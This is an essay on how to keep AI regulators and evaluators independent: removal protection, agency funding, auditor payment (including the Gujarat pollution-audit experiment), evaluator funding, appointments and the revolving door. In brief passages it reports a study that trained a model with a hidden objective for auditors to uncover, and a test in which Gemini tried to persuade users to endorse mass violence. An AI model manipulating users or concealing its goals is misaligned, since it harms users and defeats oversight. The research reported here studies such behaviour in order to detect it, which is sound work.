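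For 91 years this protection rested on a case about the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law. President Franklin Roosevelt dismissed one of its commissioners, William Humphrey, over policy differences. After Humphrey died, his executor sued for his unpaid salary. In *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), the Supreme Court held that Congress could protect the commissioners from such dismissals because their work was more like that of a legislature or a court than that of the executive.

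In March 2025 President Trump fired two FTC commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He wrote that their continued service was "inconsistent with my administration's priorities", according to NOTUS's *Supreme Court Expands Trump's Power Over Independent Agencies*. Slaughter sued, and on 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled against her 6–3.

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the majority reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to the president alone. Officials who use that power do so on his behalf, so he must be able to remove them at will. The FTC issues binding rules, decides cases and sues companies in federal court, and the Court classed these powers as executive. It therefore struck down the commissioners' protection from at-will removal and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*.

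The three dissenting judges pointed out that the Constitution has no general rule on removing officials and that Congress had been creating independent agencies since 1887. They also objected that the majority treated the central bank, the Federal Reserve, separately. On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the Court allowed Lisa Cook, one of the bank's governors, to stay in her job while her case continued. The Congressional Research Service reads this decision as upholding the governors' protection from removal because of the bank's distinct history. Bomboy (2026), in *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*, says the Court ruled more narrowly, on the ground that the administration had not given Cook a chance to argue her case.

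The decision probably rules out removal protection for the head of any American AI regulator with real power over developers, such as the power to stop a launch. The Court held that an agency exercises executive power when it carries out a mandate from Congress "against private parties". An institute that only tested models and published the results might fall outside that description, so Congress could perhaps still protect its director from removal.

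### What protection leaves uncorrected

Suppose a regulator concludes that a developer's new model is unsafe, and the president wants the model on sale before an election. If he can dismiss her at will, he may not need to ask her to change her report, but if she is protected from removal, he has to persuade her or wait.

Now suppose the same regulator has come to share the developer's outlook and approves everything the developer submits. A new president who promised stricter oversight usually can't dismiss the regulator for being too sympathetic to the industry. Removal protection therefore guards against political capture but also preserves existing industry capture. It is most useful when the original appointment was sound and someone other than the president, such as a court or an outside reviewer, can correct individual decisions.

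Job security also affects bribery a little. In the earlier example, a well-paid overseer with ten years left in the job would need a bribe of at least $700,000. If she faces a 30% chance each year of losing her job for political reasons, she can expect to keep it for only about 3.2 more years, and the smallest bribe worth taking falls to about $360,000. A frontier developer could easily afford either sum, so the effect on political pressure is a stronger reason to protect overseers from removal.

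Secure funding protects a regulator much less when a president can replace its head. Congress gave the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which oversees consumer lending, the right to draw money from the Federal Reserve without a yearly vote. The Supreme Court upheld this arrangement in 2024. In February 2025, President Trump's new acting director told the Federal Reserve that the bureau would not take its next payment, a decision that required no vote in Congress.

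### Dismissals at central banks

Central banks offer the longest record of what happens when politicians can remove a specialised official. Governments often want low interest rates before an election, even if higher inflation follows. A governor who expects to lose her job for refusing has a reason to keep them low.

*Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes* (Alex Cukierman, Steven Webb and Bilin Neyapti, 1992) compared the central bank laws of 72 countries with their inflation rates. Industrial countries that gave their central banks more legal independence tended to have lower inflation. In developing countries the law made little difference, but inflation was higher where central bank governors changed more often. A government willing to ignore the law could apparently force a governor out regardless of her contract.

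A government may dismiss its central bank governor because prices are already rising, so frequent changes of governor don't necessarily cause inflation. Axel Dreher, Jan-Egbert Sturm and Jakob de Haan found evidence of this in *Does high inflation cause central bankers to lose their job?* (2008), which drew on the terms of governors in 137 countries from 1970 to 2004. High inflation, elections and political instability all made a governor more likely to be replaced.

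The sequence is clearer in Turkey. In March 2021 the central bank under Naci Ağbal raised its main interest rate from 17% to 19%. President Erdoğan dismissed him two days later, after only four months in the job, and the currency fell sharply when markets reopened. Ağbal's successor began cutting rates that autumn, and annual inflation passed 80% in 2022. The war in Ukraine and high energy prices contributed, but most comparable countries had far lower inflation.

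Undermining an AI regulator would attract less notice than undermining a central bank. Markets react within hours when a president dismisses a central bank governor, and the public sees inflation figures every month. If a president dismissed an AI regulator for delaying a model's release, share prices might well rise, and years could pass before anyone knew whether the delay had been justified.

### The American, British and European bodies

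The main public bodies for frontier AI differ more in legal standing than in purpose. The table shows their position in late 2026, except for the British and European staff numbers, which come from the bodies' own websites in 2025.

| | United States (CAISI) | United Kingdom (AISI) | European Union (AI Office) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget | $10 million a year | Roughly $80 million a year | Part of the EU budget |
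| Staff | Very small, with departures in 2026 | More than 100 technical staff | More than 125 |
| Legal basis | No act of Congress | No act of Parliament | The AI Act |
| Head's tenure | No protected term; acting head since July 2026 | No term in statute | No term in the AI Act |
| Change of name or mission | Renamed in 2025 and 2026 | Renamed and refocused in 2025 | Gained power to fine developers in 2026 |

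The American centre has been the least stable. The Biden administration launched it as the AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 the commerce secretary renamed it CAISI, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days, the Associated Press reported in *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and the head of the centre's parent institute took over as acting director, according to Bennet's *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (2026).

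By November the centre had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It had also stopped publishing its research, and Congress had been asking why since August. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently become more directly involved, and that the centre's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that the government would alter or suppress findings to suit the industry. Others thought that closer ties to the president might bring the centre more influence and money.

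These events would fit political capture, but they don't establish it. The officials spoke anonymously, and a centre that had lost staff might stop publishing because it had too few people. The definition is also hard to apply, because political capture works against a regulator's legal purpose, and Congress has never set one for this centre. A president can therefore change its mission without violating a founding statute, which leaves critics no fixed standard to hold him to.

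The centre's $10 million budget is about an eighth of the British institute's, according to the Associated Press, and about what Anthropic earns in 80 minutes at its third-quarter rate. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. It may want a competent tester whose approval carries weight, and it may also expect some gratitude. Either way, even a taxpayer-funded overseer isn't fully independent of the industry if it needs a developer's help to win its budget.

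The British institute has more money and staff, but its legal position is just as weak. The government set it up in 2023 and could close it without asking Parliament. In February 2025 the government renamed it from the AI Safety Institute to the AI Security Institute and directed it towards national security and crime and away from bias and freedom of speech. The narrower focus may have improved its work, but the change shows how easily a later government could direct the institute away from a subject that embarrassed an important company.

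The European AI Office has the strongest legal basis. The AI Act lets the Commission fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A commissioner who wanted to weaken oversight could leave these powers unused, assign fewer staff to the work or move the office's head. The head is a Commission official, and EU staff rules let the Commission transfer officials in the interests of the service. Permanent civil servants are well protected against losing their salaries, but much less so against losing a particular post.

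### Powers without money or tenure

A draft congressional bill from June 2026 would have written CAISI into law and authorised $100 million a year for it from 2027 to 2029, according to FedScoop. Its sponsors then split it into several bills. A House committee approved one that would give CAISI a legal basis and authorise its funding (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). By mid-September, the full House had not voted on any of the bills (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Authorisation only permits spending, so Congress would still have to vote the money each year.

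The regulatory powers went into a different bill, the FRONTIER Act. It would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would write the rules for frontier developers and license IVOs. The Secretary of Commerce would appoint this official, and the bill does not require the Senate's consent. It also sets no fixed term, provides no protection from removal and appropriates no money for the office. The Under Secretary could charge large developers a fee, but only enough to cover the cost of registering them.

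If an IVO found an imminent catastrophic risk, the Secretary would have to consult the Under Secretary but would decide alone whether to suspend the model. An Under Secretary who disagreed too openly could expect to lose the job, since under a long-standing principle whoever has the power to appoint an official can also dismiss them unless a law says otherwise.

Congress could try to add such a provision. According to the Congressional Research Service, *Trump v. Slaughter* left open how far Congress can protect officials who work under a department head. But the exception the Court had recognised in earlier cases covered officials with limited duties and no policymaking role. An Under Secretary who wrote binding rules for the whole industry would be hard to fit into that exception.

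The research service suggests other ways for Congress to limit a president's control. Congress could require the Senate to approve appointments, or give the powers to a commission that could act only with a quorum or a large majority. If the two main parties shared the seats, a large majority would usually require votes from both. However, the president could now dismiss the other party's members and leave their seats empty.

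A commission without enough members could not act, and who benefits would depend on the rule for releasing a model. If developers needed approval before a launch, the vacancies would block every new model, and developers would press the president to fill the seats. If they could launch unless the commission objected, they would face no oversight until enough seats were filled.

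## What happens when a developer chooses and pays its auditor?

An auditor that depends on repeat business has a reason to be lenient even if its client never asks it to be, because both sides know before the work begins that the client is more likely to return after a clean report than after a damning one. In Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, the California legislator Rebecca Bauer-Kahan repeats what AI evaluators have told her: "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in."

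### How leniency pays

Let V be the profit an auditor expects from a client in future years, and let d be the amount by which a failed report raises the chance that the client leaves. A strict report then costs the auditor dV on average. A lenient report costs it qL, where q is the chance that someone later discovers the mistake and traces it to the auditor, and L is the business the auditor would then lose. Leniency pays if

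dV > qL.

Suppose a developer brings an evaluator $2 million in profit a year and would normally stay for five years, so V is $10 million. If a failed report raises the chance of losing the developer by 40 percentage points, issuing one costs the evaluator $4 million on average. If a public scandal would cost the evaluator $50 million, leniency is more profitable as long as the chance of exposure is below 8%. If the scandal would instead come only after ten years, and the evaluator discounts future losses by 10% a year, the $50 million counts as about $19 million today, and leniency is more profitable up to a 21% chance of exposure.

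A developer can reward a lenient auditor by hiring it again. Unlike a bribe, this leaves no evidence, because the developer pays an ordinary fee for the next audit and nobody can show that a stricter auditor would have lost the work.

Audits can become more lenient overall even if no auditor ever changes how it judges cases. In a market of ten honest audit firms, five might tend to settle doubtful cases in the client's favour. If clients switch firms only when they fail, the five lenient firms would have most of the business after a few years.

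### Where reputation is enough

An auditor's concern for its reputation protects the public only if its mistakes are discovered soon and can be traced to it. A laboratory that passes a faulty kettle may hear about it within weeks, because the kettles all fail in the same way and carry the laboratory's mark. An AI auditor has less to fear, because years may pass before anyone misuses a dangerous capability, and investigators may never learn which model a criminal used. The developer will probably have changed the model or its safeguards by then, so the auditor can reply that the version it tested was safe.

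An auditor may face only a small penalty even when people trace a mistake to it. In *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, the policy analyst Keller Scholl contrasts Arthur Andersen, which lost its clients after Enron collapsed, with the accountants of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX, who paid a fine of just $745,000. Scholl adds that governments have deliberately avoided destroying large accounting firms because so few are left. Qualified AI evaluators are even scarcer, so a government would probably hesitate to ban one.

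### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on this problem comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment, run with the state's pollution regulator, that changed who chose and paid the auditors.

From 1996, Gujarat required highly polluting plants to have a yearly audit. Each plant hired a private firm, which visited three times a year, measured air and water pollution, and sent its report to the plant and the regulator. Audit teams had to renew their certification every two years, and a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row and could lose its certification for a false report. But plants paid only about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit on average, while an honest audit of a typical textile plant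 would have cost about 40,000 rupees, so some auditors can't have taken all the readings they reported.

The experiment covered all 473 plants subject to these audits in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile factories. The researchers randomly chose 233 of them for a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

1. **Random assignment.** The researchers drew an auditor for each plant, and the plant had to use it.
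2. **Central payment.** A common fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough for the measurements and a modest profit.
3. **Back-checks.** Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. **Incentive pay, in the second year only.** The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

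Near the end of the second year, the colleges also checked some of the plants under the old system, so the researchers could compare auditors' reports with independent readings in both groups. In the table, "just below the limit" means 75% to 100% of the limit, and the particles are soot and dust from boilers.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings that auditors falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |
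| Particle readings just below the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Particle readings just below the limit, according to back-checks | 19% | 14% |

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particles, but the back-checks found 59% of plants above it. The auditors apparently chose numbers low enough to pass without attracting attention. The new system cut false "compliant" readings by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more honestly at the plants that had not chosen them, so better auditors joining the new system can't explain the result.

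About six months after the last audits, plants in the new system also polluted less than those in the old one, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. The estimate depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the old system, and it falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers cap the most extreme readings. Nearly all of the improvement came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed.

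The regulator's enforcement habits explain this pattern. It threatened to close a plant or cut off its power in fewer than 10% of cases where pollution was up to one and a half times the limit, but in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit. Honest reports changed behaviour where the regulator was prepared to act on them. An honest audit of an AI model would probably achieve little if no regulator or customer would respond to a bad result.

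### A package of measures

Duflo and colleagues tested the four measures together, so they can't say how much each one contributed, but they have some weaker evidence on incentive pay and back-checks. Auditors' pollution readings in the new system jumped at the start of the second year, when incentive pay began, even though actual pollution was falling. Auditors also reported more accurately at plants under the old system after an unexpected back-check there.

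The four measures probably depend on one another. If a central fund pays but the plant still chooses, the plant can shop for a lenient auditor. If the regulator assigns auditors but lets the fee fall below the cost of testing, auditors will still invent readings. Without back-checks, auditors could accept higher pay and still take a side payment. A government that copied only the cheapest measure could not expect the same result.

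In 2012, the regulator's leadership approved reforms based on the experiment, and it introduced them in January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), which helped fund the research. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* confirms that the new guidelines require random assignment. The published experiment lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that back-checkers might eventually collude with auditors.

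The experiment differs from AI auditing in important ways. The researchers raised the money for the central fund themselves, so they did not test a fund that depends on the companies under audit. They could also draw on dozens of audit firms, whereas only a handful of teams can evaluate a frontier model. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year in fields where auditors need time to learn a client's systems, which is the case in AI.

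Back-checks might be easier in AI in one respect, because a developer can keep an exact copy of the model that the auditor tested, and a second team can repeat the test on that copy months later. A factory's emissions change from day to day, so a second reading never measures quite the same thing. A regulator would have to require developers to keep the copy, and the second team would need as much access as the first.

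Gujarat's auditors also had reputations, but these did not simply encourage honesty. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found in *What Does Reputation Buy?* that some auditors did good work even under the old system. They suggest that these auditors survived by using their good name to shield selected clients from the regulator. Plants with better auditors incurred fewer costly penalties, and the better auditors seemed to earn more, though the estimates are imprecise. An AI developer could similarly send its safest model to the most respected evaluator and a model it has doubts about to another.

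### Rating agencies and inspection garages

Credit ratings are the best-known case of an auditor's customer influencing the result. Rating agencies charged investors for bond ratings until the early 1970s, when they began charging the companies that issued the bonds. Moody's switched a few years before Standard & Poor's (S&P), and *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares their ratings of the same bonds. While S&P still charged investors, its ratings were lower than Moody's. After S&P began charging issuers in 1974, its ratings rose and the gap closed.

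Before 2008, banks bundled home loans into securities and paid credit rating agencies such as Moody's to rate them. A bank that expected a poor rating from one agency could go to another. The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (2011) reported that Moody's revenue from rating such structured products rose from $199 million in 2000 to $887 million in 2006. Between 2000 and 2007, Moody's gave its highest rating to nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities. It eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had given that rating in 2006.

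The credit rating agencies also used poor models and underestimated how far house prices could fall, so payment was not the only cause of their inaccurate ratings. But research that Duflo and colleagues cite points to a conflict of interest. Within a single agency, the team that monitored existing ratings judged complex securities more accurately than the team that dealt with customers, and the gap between their judgments predicted later downgrades.

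Moody's settled with the American authorities in 2017 for about $864 million, slightly less than its revenue from structured products in 2006 alone. A manager deciding in 2006 whether to turn away a bank's business had little reason to worry about a penalty that would come eleven years later.

In 2008 New York's attorney general got credit rating agencies to agree to charge for their reviews in advance, but the banks still chose the agency. In 2010 the US Senate voted 64–35 for a board that would assign agencies to new securities, but the final law required a study instead.

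The same incentive exists in vehicle inspection, where thousands of small garages compete. In New York State, private garages test cars' emissions, and drivers choose the garage. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce, Snyder and Toffel, 2013) analysed 28 million tests at more than 11,000 garages. Garages with more competitors nearby passed more cars and were more likely to lose a customer whose car they failed. Thomas Hubbard found in a 2002 study of California's emissions tests that drivers were 30% more likely to return to a garage that had passed their car than to one that had failed it.

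New York restricted what garages could charge for a test, so they could not easily compete on price and had more reason to compete on leniency. Fixed fees could give AI evaluators the same incentive if developers still choose among them.

These customers also wanted a certificate more than information, because a driver gains nothing from learning that her exhaust harms other people. A developer that needs an audit only because the law requires one is in much the same position. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations tend to do the minimum when they commission an assessment simply to meet a legal requirement.

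### Regulatory markets and Scholl's objection

Some proposals for AI oversight would make auditors compete. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, set out the idea in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). A government decides what outcomes it wants, such as an acceptable level of risk, and licenses private regulators to achieve them. Each developer must buy oversight from one of these regulators, which compete to find cheaper and better methods. The government withdraws the licence of any regulator that misses the required outcomes.

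The case for letting developers choose and pay a private regulator rests on speed and expertise. Governments struggle to hire machine-learning specialists, and a test written into law may be out of date within a year. A private regulator that invented a faster way to find dangerous capabilities could win customers, so it would have a reason to invest in research. Competition would also make it harder for one complacent agency to set the standard for everybody.

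Fathom, a nonprofit led by Andrew Freedman, promotes a version built on IVOs. Developers that opt in would receive partial protection from lawsuits. Scholl describes this version as weaker than Hadfield and Clark's because the only real penalty an IVO could impose is to drop the developer, which would also end the IVO's income from that developer.

Scholl objects that developers would choose the IVO that met the government's minimum at the lowest cost and with the least delay. An IVO that spent more on finding hidden dangers would lose business. He compares this with the rating agencies, which also had government approval. Developers' customers might not correct the problem either. People who buy a building want it to meet the fire code, but a company buying an AI service might prefer a lightly checked product with more features, because most of the harm from a disaster would fall on others.

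Hadfield and Clark propose to prevent a race to the bottom by having the government license private regulators and require them all to deliver the same outcomes. This works if officials can measure those outcomes. They could measure fraud losses or privacy breaches fairly well, but not the chance of a rare catastrophe. Suppose one private regulator keeps the yearly risk of a disaster at 0.1% and a careless one lets it reach 1%. The first has a 99.5% chance of going five years without a disaster and the second has a 95% chance, so the government would probably renew both licences.

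Random assignment would stop developers from shopping for a lenient IVO, but Scholl points out that it would also remove the competition that was supposed to improve IVOs' methods. If an IVO receives the same share of the work regardless of quality, it has little commercial reason to invent a better test.

A government could preserve competition by having the body that assigns the work, rather than developers, judge the IVOs. That body could give more work, or higher fees, to the IVOs that perform best in back-checks. Assignment would still be random, but a strong IVO might have a 50% chance of getting each new model and a weaker one only 20%. Gujarat's auditors competed in roughly this way in the second year, when their pay depended on accuracy and no plant could reward them for leniency.

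This depends on a good measure of accuracy, which is harder to find in AI than in pollution control. One way to measure it could be to plant a known flaw and see who reports it. Duflo and colleagues trace this idea to a theoretical paper by Rahman (2012). In a similar test, described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Anthropic researchers and their collaborators trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to discover it. Three succeeded, but the fourth, which had less access to the model and its training data, did not. Such a test would expose an IVO that barely looks, but it would be a weaker measure of an IVO's ability to find dangers that nobody has thought of planting.

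Scholl's objection is therefore strong against a market where developers choose their own IVO, but much weaker against one where a public body assigns IVOs and checks their work. That body would then decide which IVOs prosper, so it would need protection from the influence of both IVOs and developers.

### How AI evaluators are paid now

METR, the best-known evaluator, takes no money from developers. Its funding comes mainly from donations, along with a small contract with the European AI Office. It refuses gifts made by employees of frontier developers or at their direction. It received its first large institutional funding in 2024, about $17 million from a group of donors, according to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024). By August 2026 it had raised $71 million in six months, according to the Argentine news site El Destape's *Revelan quiénes integran METR, la organización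 propuesta por Anthropic*.

That is a lot for a nonprofit, but Anthropic takes in as much in about nine hours at its third-quarter rate. The gap matters because METR recruits from the same small group of specialists as frontier developers. Elizabeth Barnes, METR's founder, writes that it competes with them directly for talent.

METR is not fully independent of developers, because they give it large amounts of free model use that it needs for evaluations, research and engineering. If a developer stopped providing this for free, METR would lose no cash income, but it would have to pay a large bill or run fewer tests.

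Commercial evaluators get money from investors as well as customers. In 2025, Irregular, which tests the security of frontier models, raised $80 million in funding led by Sequoia Capital and Redpoint Ventures. Sequoia has also invested in OpenAI, one of Irregular's customers. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which combines audits of AI agents with insurance, raised $15 million the same year from backers including an Anthropic co-founder.

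Shared investors create a risk that an investor with a small stake in the evaluator and a much larger one in the developer will care more about the developer, though they don't prove that either company has softened a report. Investors also expect growth, which is hard for an evaluator to achieve if it offends a major customer. An insurer, however, has a reason to be strict, because it may have to pay for the damage if it passes a dangerous product.

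Evaluators have some bargaining power because there are few of them. A developer that dismisses a respected team may struggle to find another with the same skills, and people would notice the change. This protection will weaken as more evaluators enter the market, unless developers lose the power to choose among them.

### Does philanthropic money create its own dependence?

Critics doubt that donations make an evaluator independent. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) maps links between AI companies, wealthy investors, charities and members of the AI Evaluator Forum, the group behind the open letter on embedded evaluators. He argues that the same billionaires invest in AI companies and fund the charities that create evaluators. He asks how people would react if a charity with similar ties to BP and Shell funded the groups that inspected those companies. David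 Sacks, a technology adviser to the Trump administration, has also criticised METR's links to people and investors connected with Anthropic, according to El Destape.

METR has received money through recommendations by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main backer, Jaan Tallinn, led Anthropic's first investment round in 2021. METR's stated ban on donations covers developers' employees but does not mention developers' investors.

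A donor who owned 0.5% of a developer worth $1.5 trillion would have a stake of $7.5 billion. If a bad safety finding cut the developer's value by 1%, the donor would lose $75 million on paper, slightly more than METR raised in those six months. Many such donors give because they fear dangerous AI, and they may want to hear bad news. But readers of a favourable report can't see the donor's motives, and Bak-Coleman is right that public trust depends partly on how the arrangement looks. Under METR's own test, which he quotes, there is a conflict of interest if a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would trust the assessment materially less.

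Donors could also push evaluators towards alarm. If most of an evaluator's money comes from people who worry about losing control of AI, a series of reassuring reports might make fundraising harder. Donors also influence which dangers evaluators study. A group that depends on them may test thoroughly for catastrophic risks and neglect discrimination or privacy, even if it reports every result accurately.

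Philanthropy pays for some work that a developer would be unlikely to commission. Founders Pledge, a charity that directs donations, describes a test by the research group FAR.AI in which Google's Gemini tried to persuade users to endorse mass violence, although it refused when users made the same request directly. After FAR.AI disclosed this, Google built its own tests for manipulation and cut Gemini's compliance on those topics by more than 50 percentage points. Founders Pledge awarded FAR.AI $500,000 for further evaluations. Founders Pledge has an interest in reporting success because it funds the work, but the case at least shows an evaluator publishing an unwelcome result without needing the developer to hire it again.

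Relying on donors is probably less dangerous for any single report than relying on the developer, because a donor doesn't normally commission the audit of a particular model or decide whether to buy the next one. The risk grows if one person provides much of the money. An evaluator could reduce it by limiting each donor's share of its income and publishing donors' stakes in AI companies. Donations are still an unreliable way to fund compulsory audits, because developers would still be legally required to have them if the donors lost interest.

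### What independence standards require

The AI Evaluator Forum's standard for outside evaluations, AEF-1, sets minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency. Its open letter bans payment that depends on the findings, which would rule out a bonus for a clean report. But a developer could still pay a fixed fee and quietly decline to hire a strict evaluator again, which is the more common problem.

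*Frontier AI Auditing*, the January 2026 proposal by Brundage and colleagues, addresses repeat business more directly. It calls for:

- mandatory disclosure of financial relationships between auditors and developers
- standard terms of engagement that prevent developers from shopping for a favourable auditor
- cooling-off periods for people who move between developers and auditors, in either direction
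- urgent work on payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit

Disclosure is the easiest of these to introduce, but it would achieve little alone. In Gujarat, the regulator, the auditors and the plants already knew that plants chose and paid their auditors. All three told the researchers before the experiment began that the audits were unreliable, yet the false reports continued.

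### Pooled funding

Under pooled funding, companies or governments pay into a common fund, and a third body uses it to pay auditors. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a research group in Washington, supports this for AI because she fears a repeat of the problems in the bond-rating market. Jefferson Public Radio reports that Anthropic has also endorsed the idea. Anthropic may want the credibility of a report it did not buy, but its endorsement commits it to little while no law requires anyone to pay into a fund.

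An auditor's incentive to be lenient depends on who chooses it. Suppose a fund pays each of three evaluators the same fee per model but lets developers choose among them. The evaluators can't compete on price, but a strict one will still lose work, so they face much the same temptation to be lenient as New York's garages. If the fund also assigns the evaluators, leniency no longer brings them business.

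Like rotation, random assignment would be less effective with only three evaluators, because they would keep meeting the same developers. A developer could still be slow to answer questions from an evaluator it disliked. The fund would have to choose at random from teams qualified to test for the risk in question, since an expert in cyberattacks may know little about biological weapons. It would also have to pay enough for a thorough test. An official could learn a lot by comparing each fee with the cost of the staff time and computing power an honest evaluation would need. In Gujarat, a fee below the cost of an honest audit was the clearest warning sign before anyone repeated a measurement.

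## How do appointments and later careers affect overseers?

The people who run a regulator, or a fund that assigns auditors, owe their jobs to whoever appointed them and will usually need another job afterwards. Either can lead them to treat a developer leniently, even without a bribe. Their earlier careers matter too, since many of the people who know the most about frontier models gained that knowledge while working for a developer.

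### Who chooses the regulator

Governments fill the top posts at regulators in five main ways, and each gives the appointee someone different to please.

| Method | Whom the appointee has reason to please | How a developer could exploit it |
|---|---|---|
| A minister or president decides alone | That politician | Persuade one person |
| A politician nominates and the legislature consents | The politician and the legislators with the deciding votes | Lobby a few legislators to block a strict candidate |
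| An expert panel selects | The profession that supplies the panel | Rely on panel members who share its outlook |
| Interest groups hold reserved seats | The group behind each seat | Gain a guaranteed share of the votes |
| Voters elect | Voters and campaign donors | Pay for a friendly candidate's campaign |

A minister acting alone can fill a post quickly, and the FRONTIER Act's Under Secretary would be appointed this way. Requiring legislative consent adds a public hearing, where legislators can ask a candidate about shares and former employers, but it also gives opponents a second chance to block the appointment. If the president's party holds 53 of the 100 US Senate seats and the other party votes against a nominee, developers need to win over only four senators to defeat the nomination.

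An expert panel can judge technical skill better than most ministers can. But a panel that understands frontier AI will probably include people who have worked for developers or hope to, and they may see a candidate with the same background as the natural choice. This is cultural capture during selection, and it is hard to notice because everyone on the shortlist is qualified.

Reserved seats, which Hassabis's proposed standards body would include, at least make interests visible. But if the industry holds three seats on a board of nine and its representatives vote together, they need two of the other six members for a majority, while their opponents need five.

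A government can combine methods, for example by letting a panel draw up a shortlist, a minister choose from it and the legislature confirm the choice. A developer would then have to influence three bodies instead of one. This process is slower, though, and a minister who dislikes the shortlist may leave the post empty.

### What happens when voters choose

Some American states elect the commissioners who regulate electricity and telephone prices, and in others the governor or legislature appoints them. Besley and Coate (2003), in *Elected Versus Appointed Regulators*, explain why the method of selection might matter. A voter's single vote for governor has to cover taxes, schools and crime as well as electricity. Few people choose a governor based on electricity regulation, so a governor can appoint a commissioner who favours the power companies and lose almost no votes. If voters elect the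 commissioner separately, electricity is the only issue in the race, and parties have a reason to put up a candidate who favours consumers.

Besley and Coate compared electricity prices across states over several decades and found that households paid less in states with elected regulators. In a survey of the field, Besley cites research by Smart that found lower telephone rates in such states in 1985. He also cites a study that found a sharp fall in the market value of life insurers doing business in California after the passage of Proposition 103, which made the state's insurance commissioner an elected official. The proposition's price cuts applied to car and property insurance, so the fall in life insurers' value suggests that investors feared the elected commissioner as well as the cuts.

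States did not decide at random whether to elect their regulators, and those with more consumer-minded voters may have been more likely to do so. Prices can also be too low. Besley reports evidence that utilities' credit ratings suffered under elected regulators, which could make it more expensive for utilities to build new plants.

Elections would probably work less well for AI safety. Voters see their electricity bills every month, but they can't see whether a regulator tested a model properly. An elected AI regulator might win more votes by promising cheap access to the newest models, and candidates would need campaign money that developers could easily supply. When an appointment is one of many decisions and gets little public notice, it favours whoever is paying attention. A separate public hearing and a recorded vote on each AI regulator would give voters some of the information an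 election would provide.

### Two theories of the revolving door

Most regulators eventually leave for another job, often in the industry they oversaw. The theory economists call rent-seeking, or quid pro quo, holds that regulators go easy on future employers to earn a job or avoid hurting their chances of getting one. The human-capital theory, whose banking version is called regulatory schooling, holds that companies hire former officials for their knowledge of the rules. This gives ambitious officials a reason to be tough, because winning a hard case in public shows their skill.

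Suppose a job at a developer is worth J more to an official than her current one. A favour to the developer that raises her chance of getting the job by f is worth fJ to her, and strict, skilful work that raises it by s is worth sJ. She gains more from leniency only if f is larger than s. A wider pay gap increases J, which widens the advantage of whichever option is already worth more to her.

Both theories can hold for the same person. An official might be strict in general, to build a reputation, but lenient in the few cases that involve the company she wants to join. A study that compares only average strictness would miss the leniency.

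### Evidence of favours

The most detailed evidence comes from the US patent office. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) linked about one million patent applications to the examiners who decided them and to the law firms that later hired some of those examiners. The office assigns applications roughly at random within each narrow technical field, so examiners can't choose easy cases from a favourite firm. A supervisor has to approve a junior examiner's decisions but often does little more than sign them.

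Patent examiners granted 12.6% to 17.6% more patents to firms that later hired them, a difference of 8.5 to 11.9 percentage points in the grant rate. The lower estimate comes from comparisons with the same examiner's and the same firm's other cases, so it does not merely reflect lenient examiners or firms with strong applications.

An examiner might still favour a particular firm for innocent reasons, so Tabakovic and Wollmann ran further tests:

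- Examiners were also more generous to firms in the same postal district as their eventual employer, which they might have joined but didn't.
- The favouritism was strongest in years when firms were hiring many examiners.
- Examiners who later left for a law firm granted more patents to firms near their old university, where they were more likely to end up working. Examiners who stayed at the office showed no such pattern.
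- Later patents cited the favoured ones 21% to 27% less often, which suggests that the examiners had accepted weaker inventions.

Together, these results are strong evidence that the hope of a job affected decisions. They don't show that anyone made a deal, because an unspoken understanding would produce the same pattern. They also can't show whether the patent office would do better without the revolving door, since the prospect of a private job may attract better examiners and make them work harder.

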